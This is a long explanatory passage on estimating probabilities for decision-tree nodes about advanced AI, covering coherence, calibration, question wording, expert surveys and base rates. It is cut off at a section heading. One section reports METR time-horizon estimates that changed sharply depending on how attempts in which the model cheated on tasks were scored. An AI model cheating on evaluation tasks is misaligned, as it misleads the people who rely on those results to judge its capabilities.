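# Assigning probabilities to the nodes of a decision tree about advanced AI when evidence is thin

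## Decision trees and what a subjective probability means

A decision tree is a diagram of choices, uncertain events and outcomes, read from left to right. Magee (1964), in *Decision Trees for Decision-Making*, explained the method to managers with the example of a chemical company that had to choose between a small plant and a large one. Decision analysis, the discipline that relies on such diagrams, dates from the same decade.

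People who plan around advanced AI can draw the same kind of diagram, but it is hard for them to assign the probabilities. The events that matter to them, such as an AI system doing months of research unaided or two rival powers signing an agreement on AI, have never happened, so nobody can look up how often they do. A planner who declines to write down a probability still has to spend the money or keep it, and either choice makes sense only if the planner assumes something about how likely the events are.

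### The parts of a tree

In an example with invented numbers, a funder can spend 1 unit of money on inspection tools, meaning methods one country could use to check that another is keeping to an international agreement on AI. The funder gains 50 units if three events all happen.

- A: by the end of 2029 an AI system carries out a months-long research project without human help. Probability 0.5.
- B, given A: by the end of 2031 the US and China sign an agreement limiting AI development, with inspection. Probability 0.10.
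- C, given A and B: the agreement needs these tools and nobody else has built them. Probability 0.6.

The tree begins at a decision node, usually drawn as a square, where the funder chooses. One branch, keeping the money, ends there with a value of 0. The other leads to chance nodes for A, B and C, in that order. *Introduction to Decision Trees* defines a chance node as a point where the decision maker learns whether an event has occurred. The order of the nodes therefore shows what the funder knows when choosing. This funder has to commit the money before learning anything about A. A funder who could wait until 2030 and then decide would face a different tree, with the decision node after the node for A.

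The branches at a chance node must not overlap and must cover everything that could happen, so their probabilities add up to 1 (SmartOrg, *Decision Analysis for the Professional*, 2021). The funder's 0.10 for B therefore leaves 0.90 for all other outcomes combined, including an agreement without inspection, a signature in 2032, and no agreement.

Every probability to the right of the first node is conditional on the events to its left having happened. The US Bureau of Reclamation's *Event Trees*, a manual for engineers who assess dams and levees, contains a warning about this that also applies to trees about AI. In one of its examples, a dam has a flaw, water starts to erode it from the inside, the erosion continues, and several steps later the dam gives way. An engineer estimating the chance that erosion continues must suppose that the flaw exists and that erosion has already started, even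 if both are very unlikely.

The 0.6 at node C likewise applies only to cases in which the AI milestone has passed and Washington and Beijing have signed the agreement, which the tree puts at 5% of all cases. Someone who lowers C to 0.2 because the agreement seems far-fetched counts that doubt twice, since the agreement's own probability already includes it. The joint probability, the chance that every event on the path happens, then falls from 0.03 to 0.01, and the funder keeps money that it should have spent.

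The joint probability of a path is the product of the probabilities along it. In the textbook's example, an instrument maker is bidding against a single rival. Its staff give a 35% chance that the rival bids under $500,000 and a 25% chance that their own costs come in under $300,000, so the probability of both is 0.35 × 0.25, or 0.0875. This case is simpler than the funder's in that the rival's bid has no bearing on the firm's costs, so the staff can use the same cost figures on every branch and put the two nodes in either order. In the funder's tree, the 0.10 for an agreement applies only if A has happened. Without A, the chance of an agreement might be quite different, but the tree can omit that number because the funder then gains nothing whether or not there is an agreement.

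The option to spend has four possible paths:

| Path | Calculation | Joint probability | Value to the funder |
|---|---|---|---|
| A does not happen | 0.5 | 0.50 | −1 |
| A happens, B does not | 0.5 × 0.90 | 0.45 | −1 |
| A and B happen, C does not | 0.5 × 0.10 × 0.4 | 0.02 | −1 |
| A, B and C all happen | 0.5 × 0.10 × 0.6 | 0.03 | +49 |

The expected value is the sum of each path's value multiplied by its joint probability. The three losing paths contribute −0.97 and the winning path +1.47, which leaves 0.5 units. Keeping the money has an expected value of 0, so on these numbers the funder should spend. The break-even joint probability is 0.02, since 0.02 × 50 just covers the cost. Cutting the probability at any single node by one third would lower the winning path's joint probability to that level.

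The 0.5 units is what the funder would gain per project, on average, over a long run of separate projects like this one. No single path pays that amount, and in 97 cases out of 100 the funder loses its stake. Averaging this way treats the fiftieth unit as worth as much to the funder as the first, which is probably close enough for a large funder making a small grant. Bureau of Reclamation analysts use the same method to estimate deaths from dam failures. They multiply the probability of each path to failure by the deaths it would cause, then add across the ends of the tree to get an expected annual loss of life.

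### Probability as a degree of belief

The arithmetic takes a minute, but the meaning of the 0.10 at node B is less obvious because there is no series of past US–China agreements on AI to base it on.

A subjective probability is a number from 0 to 1 that states how strongly a person expects an event. SmartOrg's textbook gives the example of three people who are asked how likely it is that a new area contains oil. The company president, relying on long experience, says 20%. A technical expert who has just studied the seismic data says 60%. A worker at the drilling site, where they have just struck oil, says 100%. The textbook considers all three right, provided that each has made competent use of what he or she knows. The number depends on the person and the evidence, so there is no single "correct" probability to discover. One can still criticise such a number, for example on the grounds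 that the president could have read the seismic report.

Safety engineers have used probabilities of this kind for decades. A document from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission uses the terms "subjective probabilities" and "degrees of belief" to distinguish expert judgements from relative frequencies, and the Bureau of Reclamation's *Probability and Statistics* (2019) also describes the figures in its dam assessments as degrees of belief. Allowing probabilities only where there is a frequency to count would rule them out in the cases where people most want a number. Understanding Uncertainty's *Subjective degree of belief* gives the example of the first heart transplant, whose surgeon put the patient's chance of survival at 70%. No similar operation had ever taken place, so the 70% made sense as a statement of the surgeon's confidence but not as a frequency.

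A number is more useful than "unlikely", even if it seems less modest, because people mean different things by the word. The textbook describes repeated exercises in which groups of senior executives put a range of probabilities on such words. In any group of moderate size, it reports, some members give ranges that do not even overlap: one person's "unlikely" is 20 to 30%, and another's is under 5%. The textbook concedes that the exercise is not rigorous science, but a gap that large would change the result at node B. The funder's tree shows a healthy profit if the probability of the agreement is 25%, and a loss if it is 4%.

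Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, argue for quantifying AI risks, partly because numbers let a decision maker compare scenarios and see which step in a scenario contributes most to the harm. They also warn that people give too much weight to numbers that look precise, and they do not claim that quantified estimates are more accurate than verbal ones.

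### Bets and coherence

O'Hagan (2019), in *Expert Knowledge Elicitation*, traces the theory of subjective probability to the Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey in 1926, with later contributions from the Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti and the American statistician Leonard Savage. People began using it seriously in decisions only in the 1960s and 1970s.

In de Finetti's account, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* gives it, a person's probability for an event is the price at which they would either buy or sell a bet that pays 1 if the event happens and nothing if it does not. A funder who puts the joint event at 0.03 therefore regards $3 as the fair price of a ticket that pays $100 if A, B and C all happen. The 0.10 at node B is a conditional probability, so it makes $10 the fair price of a ticket that pays $100 if the agreement is reached,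 with the $10 refunded if A fails. Bettors often quote odds instead, which are the probability that an event happens divided by the probability that it does not. For node B, the odds are 0.10 / 0.90, or 1 to 9.

De Finetti used betting prices to argue for obeying the rules of probability. Suppose the funder would buy a $100 ticket on "A, B and C" for $3 and a $100 ticket on "A and B but not C" for $2, but would sell a $100 ticket on "A and B" for $4. An opponent sells the funder the first two tickets for a total of $5 and buys the third for $4. If A and B both happen, the funder collects $100 on one of its two tickets and pays out $100 on the ticket it sold. Otherwise, no ticket pays out. The funder loses $1 either way because its prices break the addition rule. The first two events together make up the third, so the third ticket should have cost $5.

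Philosophers call a set of bets with a guaranteed loss a Dutch book, and de Finetti called a person's degrees of belief coherent if nobody can make a Dutch book against them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* sets out two theorems. The first is that a Dutch book can be made against any set of betting prices that breaks the rules of probability. The second, which Lehman and Kemeny each proved in 1955, is the converse: no Dutch book can be made against prices that obey the rules, at least when the number of bets is finite. Savage reached a similar result from preferences in 1954. He showed that if someone's preferences among uncertain options satisfy certain consistency axioms, exactly one set of probabilities, together with a scale of values for the outcomes, fits them.

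The betting argument has well-known problems. A person can refuse to bet, or may never meet an opponent sharp enough to exploit the error. The philosopher Alan Hájek points out that the same incoherent prices also allow a guaranteed win if each bet is reversed. Some bets also make little sense as bets. For example, before the solar eclipse of August 1999, a man in Britain placed one that would have paid him a million pounds if the world ended. Defining the price as the one a person considers fair, whether or not anyone bets, removes some of these problems. It does not help a person who would buy at 5 cents and sell at 20 but sees no single fair price in between. Such cases are one source of the view that evidence can be too thin for a single probability.

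Ramsey's point that an incoherent person's choices vary with how the options are presented survives the objections, and it does not depend on losing money. The funder in the example valued the same prospect at $4 as a whole and at $5 in two parts. Anyone who draws a decision tree divides prospects into parts, and wants the answer to stay the same however they are divided. The case for coherence seems strong enough for that purpose.

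Coherence is also a weak requirement. Changing the 0.10 at node B to 0.9 or 0.0001, and adjusting the other figures to match, would leave the tree just as coherent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that orthodox subjectivism, which demands only coherence and a rule for updating on new evidence, would let a person be certain that a sentence rules the universe. Telling a good number from a bad one requires some comparison with what happens.

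### Two measures of accuracy

Ramsey also imagined someone who habitually infers that a toadstool is unwholesome because it is yellow. He asked how confident that person should be about a given yellow toadstool, and answered that their confidence should equal the proportion of yellow toadstools that are in fact unwholesome. Forecasters now call this match between confidence and frequency calibration. About one in ten of the events to which a calibrated person gives a 10% probability will happen.

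Calibration alone is not enough to judge a forecaster. Suppose one of ten events happens. A forecaster who gave each event 10% is perfectly calibrated. A second forecaster gave 80% to the event that happened and 5% to each of the others. The second is less well calibrated, since the only event given 80% happened and none of those given 5% did, but that forecaster's advice was more useful. In 1998 the philosopher James Joyce made the general point that one set of probabilities can be better calibrated than another even though the other gives higher probabilities to every truth and lower ones to every falsehood (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Notes to Interpretations of Probability*).

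The Brier score reflects this difference. It is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. If the funder gives the agreement a probability of 0.10 and no agreement comes, that forecast scores 0.01; if one does come, it scores 0.81. In the example of the ten events, the calibrated forecaster scores 0.09 and the sharper one about 0.006.

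Both measures need a batch of forecasts with known outcomes, because a single event can show very little about a 10% forecast, whether or not the event happens.

### Chance and ignorance

A person can be uncertain about an outcome because it depends on chance and has not happened yet, or because it is already fixed but unknown to them. A fair coin toss is the usual example of the first kind, and an oil field is the usual example of the second, since the oil is either there or not before anyone drills. Even subjectivists disagree about whether this distinction is real. Ramsey allowed that coins and dice may have objective probabilities, but de Finetti did not.

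The same probability can reflect randomness or missing knowledge, and the difference shows in how the number changes with new evidence. For example, a fair coin and a trick coin that has either two heads or two tails, with nothing to show which, both have a 0.5 probability of landing heads on the first toss. If each lands heads, the probability of heads on the next toss is still 0.5 for the fair coin but rises to 1 for the trick coin.

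The 0.5 at node A resembles the trick coin more than the fair one. Much of the uncertainty concerns facts that are already fixed but unknown, such as how far current AI training methods can go, and a single laboratory result could change the number a lot. Touzet and colleagues think uncertainty about advanced AI is largely of this kind. An optimisation process, rather than a developer, sets a model's billions of internal values by fitting them to data, so developers have no blueprint from which to predict what the model will do. Outside researchers also lack access to these values, called weights. Touzet and colleagues expect this ignorance to last as long as developers keep building systems this way.

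A probability of 0.5 has the same effect on the expected value of one grant whether it reflects ignorance or a fair coin toss. The difference matters when the funder can pay for research before choosing, because research can reduce ignorance but cannot improve the odds on a fair coin. It also matters for a portfolio. If ten grants all depend on node A, they will all fail if A fails, so their results will not average out as they would if each grant depended on a separate coin toss.

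### What makes the evidence thin

Insurers price fire insurance from long records of past fires, but very few such records exist for the nodes of a decision tree about advanced AI. Touzet and colleagues sketch one such tree, which starts with a company releasing a model that can write convincing phishing messages, without sufficient safeguards. The nodes that follow are whether someone adapts it for attacks, whether existing defences detect the new method, and, if they do not, whether the attackers compromise critical infrastructure. The outcomes range from a minor disruption to a widespread failure of the power grid. Nobody has a table of past cases for the later nodes, and Touzet and colleagues note that realistic tests are not feasible either.

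Where records do exist, they soon go out of date. There are records of past phishing attempts, for example, but attackers learn from their failures and adjust the next attempt. Touzet and colleagues use phishing to show that a model will understate the risk of an eventual breach if it treats attempts as independent and equally likely to succeed. AI systems change even faster, so a frequency from three years ago may describe systems that nobody uses any more.

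Feedback also comes late. A weather forecaster who says 10% learns the next day whether it rained, and after a few months can check whether the 10% forecasts came true about one time in ten. Someone who assigns 0.10 to node B may wait until the end of 2031 for a single answer, and may never get one, because the forecast is void if A fails.

With so little evidence to constrain their judgement, experts can give probabilities that differ by a factor of a hundred or more for the more extreme outcomes of advanced AI. Suppose one adviser put the funder's joint event at 0.001 and another at 0.10. On a stake of 1, the first probability gives an expected loss of 0.95 units and the second an expected gain of 4. Both advisers could be coherent, and neither could point to a past case that would settle their disagreement.

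## Choosing the nodes and wording the question at each

The two advisers who gave the funder's joint event probabilities of 0.001 and 0.10 may expect different futures, or they may have different events in mind. If one takes "a months-long research project" to mean work worthy of a doctorate and the other any long run of routine experiments, their numbers will differ even if they expect the same future. Before asking anyone for a probability, the funder has to decide which events belong in the tree and what would count as each one happening.

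### Working back from the decision

A tree about advanced AI could contain hundreds of events. The funder can limit its size by starting from the choice between spending 1 unit and keeping it, then working out what has to happen for spending to be worthwhile. An event stays in the tree if knowing its result in advance could change the choice and somebody will be able to observe it.

Events A, B and C all bear on the choice, because the funder would keep its money if it knew that any one of them would not happen. The 2028 US presidential election may not need a node, even if it affects the probability of B. Suppose the funder thinks each party is equally likely to win, and would put node B at 0.12 under one and 0.08 under the other, which averages to the 0.10 in the tree. The joint probability is then 0.036 or 0.024, both above the break-even figure of 0.02. The funder would spend the money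 whoever wins, so a node for the election would add paths without changing the decision. If the two figures for node B were 0.14 and 0.06, the joint probability under the less favourable party would be 0.018, which is below break-even, so the election would need a node.

Two events that fail this test separately can pass it together. If a trade war would also cut the chance of an agreement by a fifth, then a trade war under the less favourable party would lower the joint probability from 0.024 to about 0.019, just below break-even. It is therefore safer to discard candidates one at a time and recheck the rest after each removal.

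Each node must also have a result that somebody can observe, which rules out other candidates. Whether Washington and Beijing trust each other matters a great deal at node B, but nobody can look up the answer. The funder can replace trust with something it would lead to, such as a signature, or treat trust as one of the reasons for the 0.10.

Once an event is in the tree, the easiest way to keep its branches from overlapping or leaving gaps is to define one branch carefully and let the other be "anything else", as at all three nodes of the funder's tree. With three or more branches, the writer has to decide where borderline cases go. If node B had separate branches for agreements with and without inspection, for example, the writer would have to choose a branch for a treaty that promises inspections but leaves the details to later talks. The number of branches can also change the probabilities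 people give.

### Finding candidate events by interview

The funder might fail to think of an event that matters. In *Conditional Trees* (2024), McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues at the Forecasting Research Institute tested a way of getting specialists to suggest such events. The project ran from May 2022 to October 2023. The final outcome in their trees was human extinction caused by AI by 2100, which they defined as a fall in the world's population below 5,000 with AI as a proximate cause.

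The researchers interviewed 24 people for about an hour each. Twenty-one were experts, mostly in AI safety, AI governance or machine learning, and three were superforecasters, generalists who had been among the most accurate in forecasting tournaments. Each interviewee first gave a probability of extinction. The interviewer then asked for events that could happen by 2030, were at least 10% likely and would raise that probability a lot. The interviewee picked the best one, added detail and gave a new probability of extinction assuming it had happened. If there was time, they repeated the exercise for 2050 and 2070. Anyone whose interview produced one of the most valuable questions would receive $1,000.

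Interviewees tended to propose dramatic events with low probabilities. The interviewers suspected that their own technique encouraged this, and they regretted not asking how likely each event was. The fixed dates also worked poorly for people who expected rapid progress in AI, so the team began letting interviewees choose their own.

A team that included the interviewers wrote 75 forecasting questions from the interview notes. Eight superforecasters, who all thought extinction from AI unlikely, rated all 75, spending about a minute on each. The team used these ratings and other criteria to choose a shorter list, and the superforecasters spent about 20 minutes on each question in it. Eleven experts who were worried about AI each rated a few of the same questions. For comparison, the superforecasters also rated popular AI questions from Metaculus and Manifold Markets, two public forecasting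 websites. The final comparison was between 13 interview questions and ten popular ones.

### Measuring how informative a question is

To compare questions, McCaslin and colleagues needed a score for how much the answer to one would be expected to change a person's probability of the final outcome. Call the final outcome U and the event in the question c, and write P(U|c) for the probability of U given c. Molly (2025), in *Conditional Forecasting as Model Parameterization*, sets out the calculation as computer code. In ordinary notation it is:

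informativeness = P(c) × D(P(U|c), P(U)) + P(not c) × D(P(U|not c), P(U))

where D(p, q) = p × ln(p/q) + (1 − p) × ln((1 − p)/(1 − q))

D, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far a new probability p has moved from an old one q. It is zero if they are equal. The formula averages the movement that would follow a yes and the movement that would follow a no, weighting each by how likely that answer is. An event that would change someone's mind completely therefore scores low if that person thinks it almost impossible.

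A person who is nearly certain about U has little left to learn, so McCaslin and colleagues divide the result by the score of a question that would settle U completely. That score is the highest possible for that person, and it equals −P(U) × ln P(U) − (1 − P(U)) × ln(1 − P(U)). The ratio is the share of the person's uncertainty about U that the answer is expected to remove.

In the funder's tree, let U be the winning path, which has a probability of 0.03, and let c be event A. If A happens, the probability of U rises to 0.10 × 0.6 = 0.06, and if A doesn't happen, it drops to 0. D(0.06, 0.03) is 0.0121 and D(0, 0.03) is 0.0305. A has a probability of 0.5, so the informativeness is the average of these, 0.0213, which is 16% of the maximum of 0.1347.

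| What the funder learns | Probability of yes | Probability of U after yes | Probability of U after no | Share of uncertainty removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whether A happens | 0.5 | 0.06 | 0 | 16% |
| Whether A and B both happen | 0.05 | 0.6 | 0 | 75% |
| Whether the more favourable party wins in 2028 | 0.5 | 0.036 | 0.024 | 0.5% |

The score doesn't depend on when the answer arrives. The agreement would remove 75% of the uncertainty, but the funder may have to wait until the end of 2031 for it, years after committing the money. McCaslin and colleagues call their measure "value of information", but decision analysts use that name for how much a fact would improve a choice, so "informativeness" is a clearer name.

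### What the comparison found

Nine of the 13 interview questions scored higher than all ten popular ones. Among questions due by 2030, the interview questions were on average nine times as informative (p = .025). If the two sets were equally informative, a gap at least that large would appear about one time in 40. For questions due between 2050 and 2070, the ratio was eleven, but McCaslin and colleagues did not count it as statistically significant (p = .10).

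The ninefold figure is a ratio of two small numbers. Even an interview question for 2030 would remove, on average, only 1.2% of a forecaster's uncertainty about extinction.

One forecaster also had a large influence on the result. The top question for 2030 concerned AI systems that stop large numbers of people from using their money, voting, travelling or going online. Its average score across eight forecasters was 3.55%, but one forecaster's score was 25% and the other seven averaged about 0.5%. The forecaster with the high score gave the event a probability of 0.5%, and would have raised their probability of extinction from 0.1% to 10% if it happened. Multiplying 0.5% by 10% gives 0.05%, so half of this person's 0.1% probability of extinction came from cases in which the event happens. Leaving out this forecaster's answer would cut the ninefold advantage to roughly sixfold.

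The way the team chose the questions probably helped the interview set too. Many of its questions reached the final comparison because the same forecasters, or colleagues standing in for the experts, had rated them highly in the quick round. The team chose the website questions for their popularity, and people on those sites often write about events that interest them for their own sake. McCaslin and colleagues acknowledge that it is no great surprise that questions written to be informative did better. They also found no statistically significant difference between any two individual questions, so the scores are a poor guide to which one is best.

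The experts' ratings suggest that how informative a question is depends heavily on who is asked. The experts' average probability of extinction was 16.8%, against 0.25% for the superforecasters. The question the experts found most informative was whether, by 2070, the world would still lack a generally capable AI system that passed several tests of alignment, or reliably pursuing what people intended. It scored 14.7% with the experts and 0.37% with the superforecasters. Only four to six experts answered each question, so this difference could be noise. The study also cannot show whether the groups differed because of their expertise or because only one was worried.

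A deeper problem is that the score measures how much people expect to change their minds, and nobody knows whether such expectations are accurate over decades. Many forecasters struggled to give consistent answers at first. Some gave answers implying that extinction and the event in the question were more likely to both happen than extinction was to happen at all, and the survey software prompted them to revise. Two forecasters roughly quadrupled their probability of extinction between the main survey in July 2023 and a later one in early 2024. McCaslin and colleagues suggest questioning the participants again once the answers to the 2030 questions are known, to see whether they change their minds as they said they would.

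For a funder with a small tree, this seems enough to justify a few interviews, but not to justify choosing which nodes to keep by their scores alone. McCaslin and colleagues recommend a cheaper version with one or two questions per interview, and suggest that language models could help write them. Molly describes a trial of that idea at a forecasting conference in 2023. Half the participants wrote questions whose answers would help predict a distant outcome, such as the share of married couples in 2050 who will be same-sex. The other half rated these and questions from a version of the language model GPT-3.5, without knowing which were which. On average, they rated the model's questions as more informative. Molly calls the tournament very small and would like a more rigorous test.

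### The clarity test

An event described in an interview is rarely defined precisely enough to forecast. Ronald Howard, a Stanford engineer and one of the founders of decision analysis, proposed the clarity test to check this. The test supposes a clairvoyant who can see every fact about the future, including every document and measurement, but will not make judgements. A question passes if the clairvoyant could answer it without asking what it means.

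"Will there be AGI by 2030?" is too vague for the clairvoyant to answer. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means a system that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people, but the clairvoyant would need to know which work, which people and at what cost. "By 2030" could also mean by the first day of that year or by the last.

The version in the funder's tree is better: by the end of 2029 an AI system carries out a months-long research project without human help. The clairvoyant would still have to ask whether the months are the time the machine runs or the time a person would need. If a human chose the topic, is that help? Does one success in a hundred attempts count, and who says that it was a success? The funder could answer these questions with a written rule, known to forecasters as resolution criteria:

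> By 31 December 2029, an AI system completes at least five of ten research projects set by an outside panel. Before the test, three researchers in the relevant field estimate that each project would take one skilled person three to six months. People may supply the question, the data and the computers, but nobody may help once the work begins. Three named judges who do not work for the developer decide by majority, before 1 July 2030, whether each result would meet the standard of a good specialist journal. A project on which the system cheated counts as a failure. If nobody runs the test in time, the answer is no.

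The judges still have to use their judgement, but their verdict is a fact that the clairvoyant can foresee. Under this rule, if a company built such a system in 2029 and kept it secret, the answer would be no even though the event the funder cares about had happened. The funder can reduce this risk by paying for the test itself. The 0.5 at node A now refers to this wording.

Nodes B and C need the same treatment. C has no date in the original tree, so the funder has to add one.

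| Node | Date | Measure | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 31 December 2029 | Five of ten projects, each worth three to six months of skilled work | Three named researchers from outside the developer |
| B | 31 December 2031 | The US and Chinese governments sign a text that limits AI development and provides for inspection | A named treaty lawyer, working from the published text |
| C | One year after signature | The inspections need something that the funder's tools can do and no other available tool can | Two arms-control engineers, with a third to break a tie |

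The question writers in the conditional trees study followed a similar routine. They drafted several versions of each question and looked for cases in which the resolution rule would give a false yes or a false no. They also considered whether anyone could realistically find out the answer, and how much a forecaster would have to read. One interviewee had suggested asking about an AI accident that killed more than 100 people or cost more than $1 billion. The question writers required the deaths or damage to occur before 2050 and the damage to fall within a single year. They excluded cases that later analyses blamed entirely on human error or malice.

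Some ideas had no natural measure. One was advanced AI that plans and understands its strategic position, as defined by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith. The question about it would be answered yes if by 2030 Carlsmith said he was at least 90% confident that such a system existed. A panel would judge instead if he was unavailable. This wording passes the clarity test, but a forecaster has to predict Carlsmith's opinion as well as the technology.

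### When a published number is the measure

Using a figure published by a third party seems to avoid the need for judges. METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, estimates a model's "time horizon", the length of task that the model completes half of the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. The funder could drop its ten projects and make node A depend on whether METR reports a horizon of at least 160 hours, about one working month.

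METR's June 2026 estimates for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol show the difficulty. They put the model's horizon at 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how METR scored the attempts in which the model cheated. The estimate is higher if those attempts count as successes than if they count as failures. With a threshold of 160 hours, the answer at node A would be yes only under the highest estimate, so two people could agree about everything the model did and still disagree about whether the event had happened.

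METR does not regard these figures as robust, and it considers any measurement above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. Resolution criteria that rely on its estimates therefore need a rule for cheating and another for estimates that METR publishes but warns against relying on. They should also name the test version, since the estimate could change if the tasks change between now and 2029, even if the models do not.

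### How wording moves the answers

People can give very different answers to two questions that seem to describe the same event. The best-known examples in AI come from AI Impacts, a research group that has surveyed machine learning researchers four times since 2016. It asks some of them when machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, and others when machines will be able to do every occupation. An occupation is made up of tasks, so the date for occupations should be no later than the date for tasks.

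*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports a 2016 survey of 352 researchers. Their combined forecast gave a 50% chance of machines doing every task within 45 years, but a 50% chance of full automation of labour only within 122 years. The gap remained in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), which covers 2,778 researchers surveyed in 2023. AI Impacts published the fourth edition of the survey in September 2026, and *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a report on the Hungarian business news site Portfolio, gives its main results.

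| Year of survey | 50% chance of every task | 50% chance of every occupation | Gap in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2138 | 77 |
| 2022 | 2059 | 2164 | 105 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 |

The gap has narrowed since 2022, but it is still far larger than the change in either date between the last two editions. According to Portfolio, the researchers behind the survey do not know why the gap is so large, but think differences in the definitions and question formats may explain part of it. People may also picture an entire job, including clients and responsibility for mistakes, when they read "occupation", and something more like a test when they read "task".

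The survey has weaknesses, but they can't easily explain the gap, since both questions went to researchers in the same sample. AI Impacts collected the latest answers in December 2024, about 21 months before publishing them. Only about 10% of the researchers it contacted replied, and people at the leading AI companies are probably under-represented because those companies now publish less at the conferences it drew its list from.

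A shift of this kind could reverse the funder's decision. Lowering node A from 0.5 to one third would bring the joint probability down to break-even. Two advisers could easily give estimates on opposite sides of break-even if one considers whether AI can do the tasks in a research project and the other considers whether it can do a researcher's job.

AI Impacts also varies how it asks about timing. With fixed probabilities, respondents name the year by which the chance of an event reaches 10%, 50% or 90%. With fixed years, they give the chance that the event will have happened within a stated number of years. Someone who names 2042 as the year for 50% should answer 50% when asked about 2042, but the fixed-years version tends to produce later dates. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, lists such framing effects among the main limitations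 of expert surveys.

Node A uses a fixed year because the funder needs a probability for a particular date. The funder could ask half of its advisers for that probability and the other half for the year by which the event has a 50% chance of happening. If the first group says 0.5 on average and the second group's typical year is 2029, the wording probably has little effect. If the second group's typical year is 2026 or 2035, some of the 0.5 comes from the wording.

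People who later quote a survey result can misstate it if the question asked about a compound event. The researchers in the 2024 edition put the chance that AI causes human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power at 18.3% on average, with a median of 10%. Portfolio warns against reading this as the chance of extinction, since the question also covers futures in which everyone survives. The equivalent mistake with the funder's tree would be to quote the 0.10 at node B as the chance of any agreement between the US and China on AI.

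### A share of votes reported as a probability

A question can also call for something other than a probability without the respondents, or even the people who wrote it, noticing. This happened in 2025 in the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), the Forecasting Research Institute's regular survey of AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers, economists and successful forecasters.

The institute described three futures for the end of 2030, with slow, moderate and rapid progress in AI. It asked what percentage of LEAP panelists would, at that date, choose each one as the best match for what had happened. The average answer for rapid progress was 23%, which the institute reported as the average expert seeing a 23% chance of rapid progress.

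Readers objected that these are different quantities. Suppose a panelist gives rapid progress a probability of 0.2, and expects 90% of the panel to choose it if it happens and 10% to choose it if it does not. The expected share is 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1, or 26%. A colleague who is certain that progress will not be rapid, but thinks 26% of the panel are enthusiasts who will choose it anyway, gives the same answer. The first panelist's best answer also depends on the scoring. If the organisers penalise the square of the error, 26% does best on average. If they penalise its absolute size, 10% does best, because the share is more likely to be 10% than 90%.

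It is unclear which question respondents thought they were answering, because the descriptions of the three futures ran to several pages and at least one respondent, a superforecaster, later said he had misread the question.

The institute's researchers defended the format, saying they wanted a question they could score. People may well disagree in 2030 about whether progress was rapid, but anyone can count the panel's votes. The researchers also argued that the panel's verdict is more trustworthy than one member's, particularly if that member is likely to call progress rapid whatever happens. They thought the problem had little effect on the report's main findings, which rested on several kinds of evidence.

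They accepted the objection to how they had described the result and corrected the report. A comment on *Introducing LEAP the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* quotes the new version, in which the average expert "thinks that 23% of LEAP panelists will say" that the world most closely resembles the rapid scenario. The new wording is accurate, but the probabilities the panelists had in mind can't be recovered from it.

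Critics also complained that respondents had no way to choose less progress than in the slow scenario, in which AI handled about half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person eight hours. One of the report's authors, who was not speaking officially for the institute, replied that "best matching" also covers progress slower than in that scenario. That is logically true, but a reader who sees a high number for "slow progress" would not guess that it includes a future in which AI hardly improves at all.

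The institute could have made its question scoreable and still asked for a probability, such as the probability that more panelists would choose "rapid" than either of the other options. In the funder's version of node A, an adviser likewise gives the probability that the judges will approve at least five projects. An adviser who doubts the judges can also give the probability that the system will really have done the work. The gap between the two probabilities shows how much of the answer depends on the judges.

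## Starting from base rates and trends

After settling the wording of a node, the funder needs an initial probability for it. Psychologists who study forecasting recommend starting with how often similar things have happened and turning to the details of the case afterwards. Most people start with the details, such as who governs in Washington and Beijing and what each side wants.

### The outside view

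In *Intuitive Prediction*, Kahneman and Tversky (1977) distinguish singular information, about the case itself, from distributional information, about the outcomes of similar cases. For a new novel, the plot and the author's name are singular information, and the sales of other novels are distributional. They argue that people rely mainly on singular information, even when it is scant and unreliable. They call using the record of similar cases the external approach, and later writers call it the outside view.

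Kahneman described his own failure to take the outside view in McKinsey Quarterly. He was on a team writing a school course that its members expected to finish in about two years. He then asked a colleague, Seymour, how similar teams had fared. Seymour estimated that 40% had never finished and that the rest had taken seven to ten years. Seymour already knew this when he forecast about two years for their own team, but he hadn't used it.

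Kahneman and Tversky call this error the planning fallacy. A building opens on time only if there are no late deliveries, strikes or freak storms. Each of these is unlikely, but if a project faces ten independent hazards, each with a 5% chance of occurring, the chance that at least one occurs is about 40%. People who think through a plan step by step tend to underestimate this combined chance.

Buehler, Griffin and Ross measured the effect in *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"* (1994). Students finishing a thesis expected to need 34 more days on average and took about 55. The researchers also tested a remedy. When students had to connect their past experience with their current assignment, about 60% finished by the date they had predicted, compared with about 30% of those not told to do so. Remembering past assignments without making that connection helped much less.

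Kahneman and Tversky's own remedy has five steps. The forecaster chooses a reference class, works out the spread of outcomes in it, makes an intuitive estimate, judges how predictable such cases are, and then moves the estimate towards the class average. In its usual statistical form, the last step is:

forecast = class average + r × (intuitive estimate − class average)

Here r is the correlation between past intuitive estimates and actual outcomes. Suppose novels of a certain type sell 4,000 copies on average, and an enthusiastic editor estimates that a new one will sell 40,000. If r is 0.3, the forecast should move 30% of the way from the average to the editor's estimate, to 14,800. If the editor's past estimates have been uncorrelated with sales, r is 0 and the forecast is 4,000 for every such book.

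Kahneman and Tversky acknowledged in 1977 that nobody had systematically evaluated this procedure. Planners have since adopted parts of it. Collins writes in *The outside view* that the planning researcher Bent Flyvbjerg built a database of major projects, which shows that planners typically overestimate demand for rail projects by 51%. Decision makers used his reference classes for the Edinburgh Tram and London's Crossrail.

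### Reference classes for an agreement

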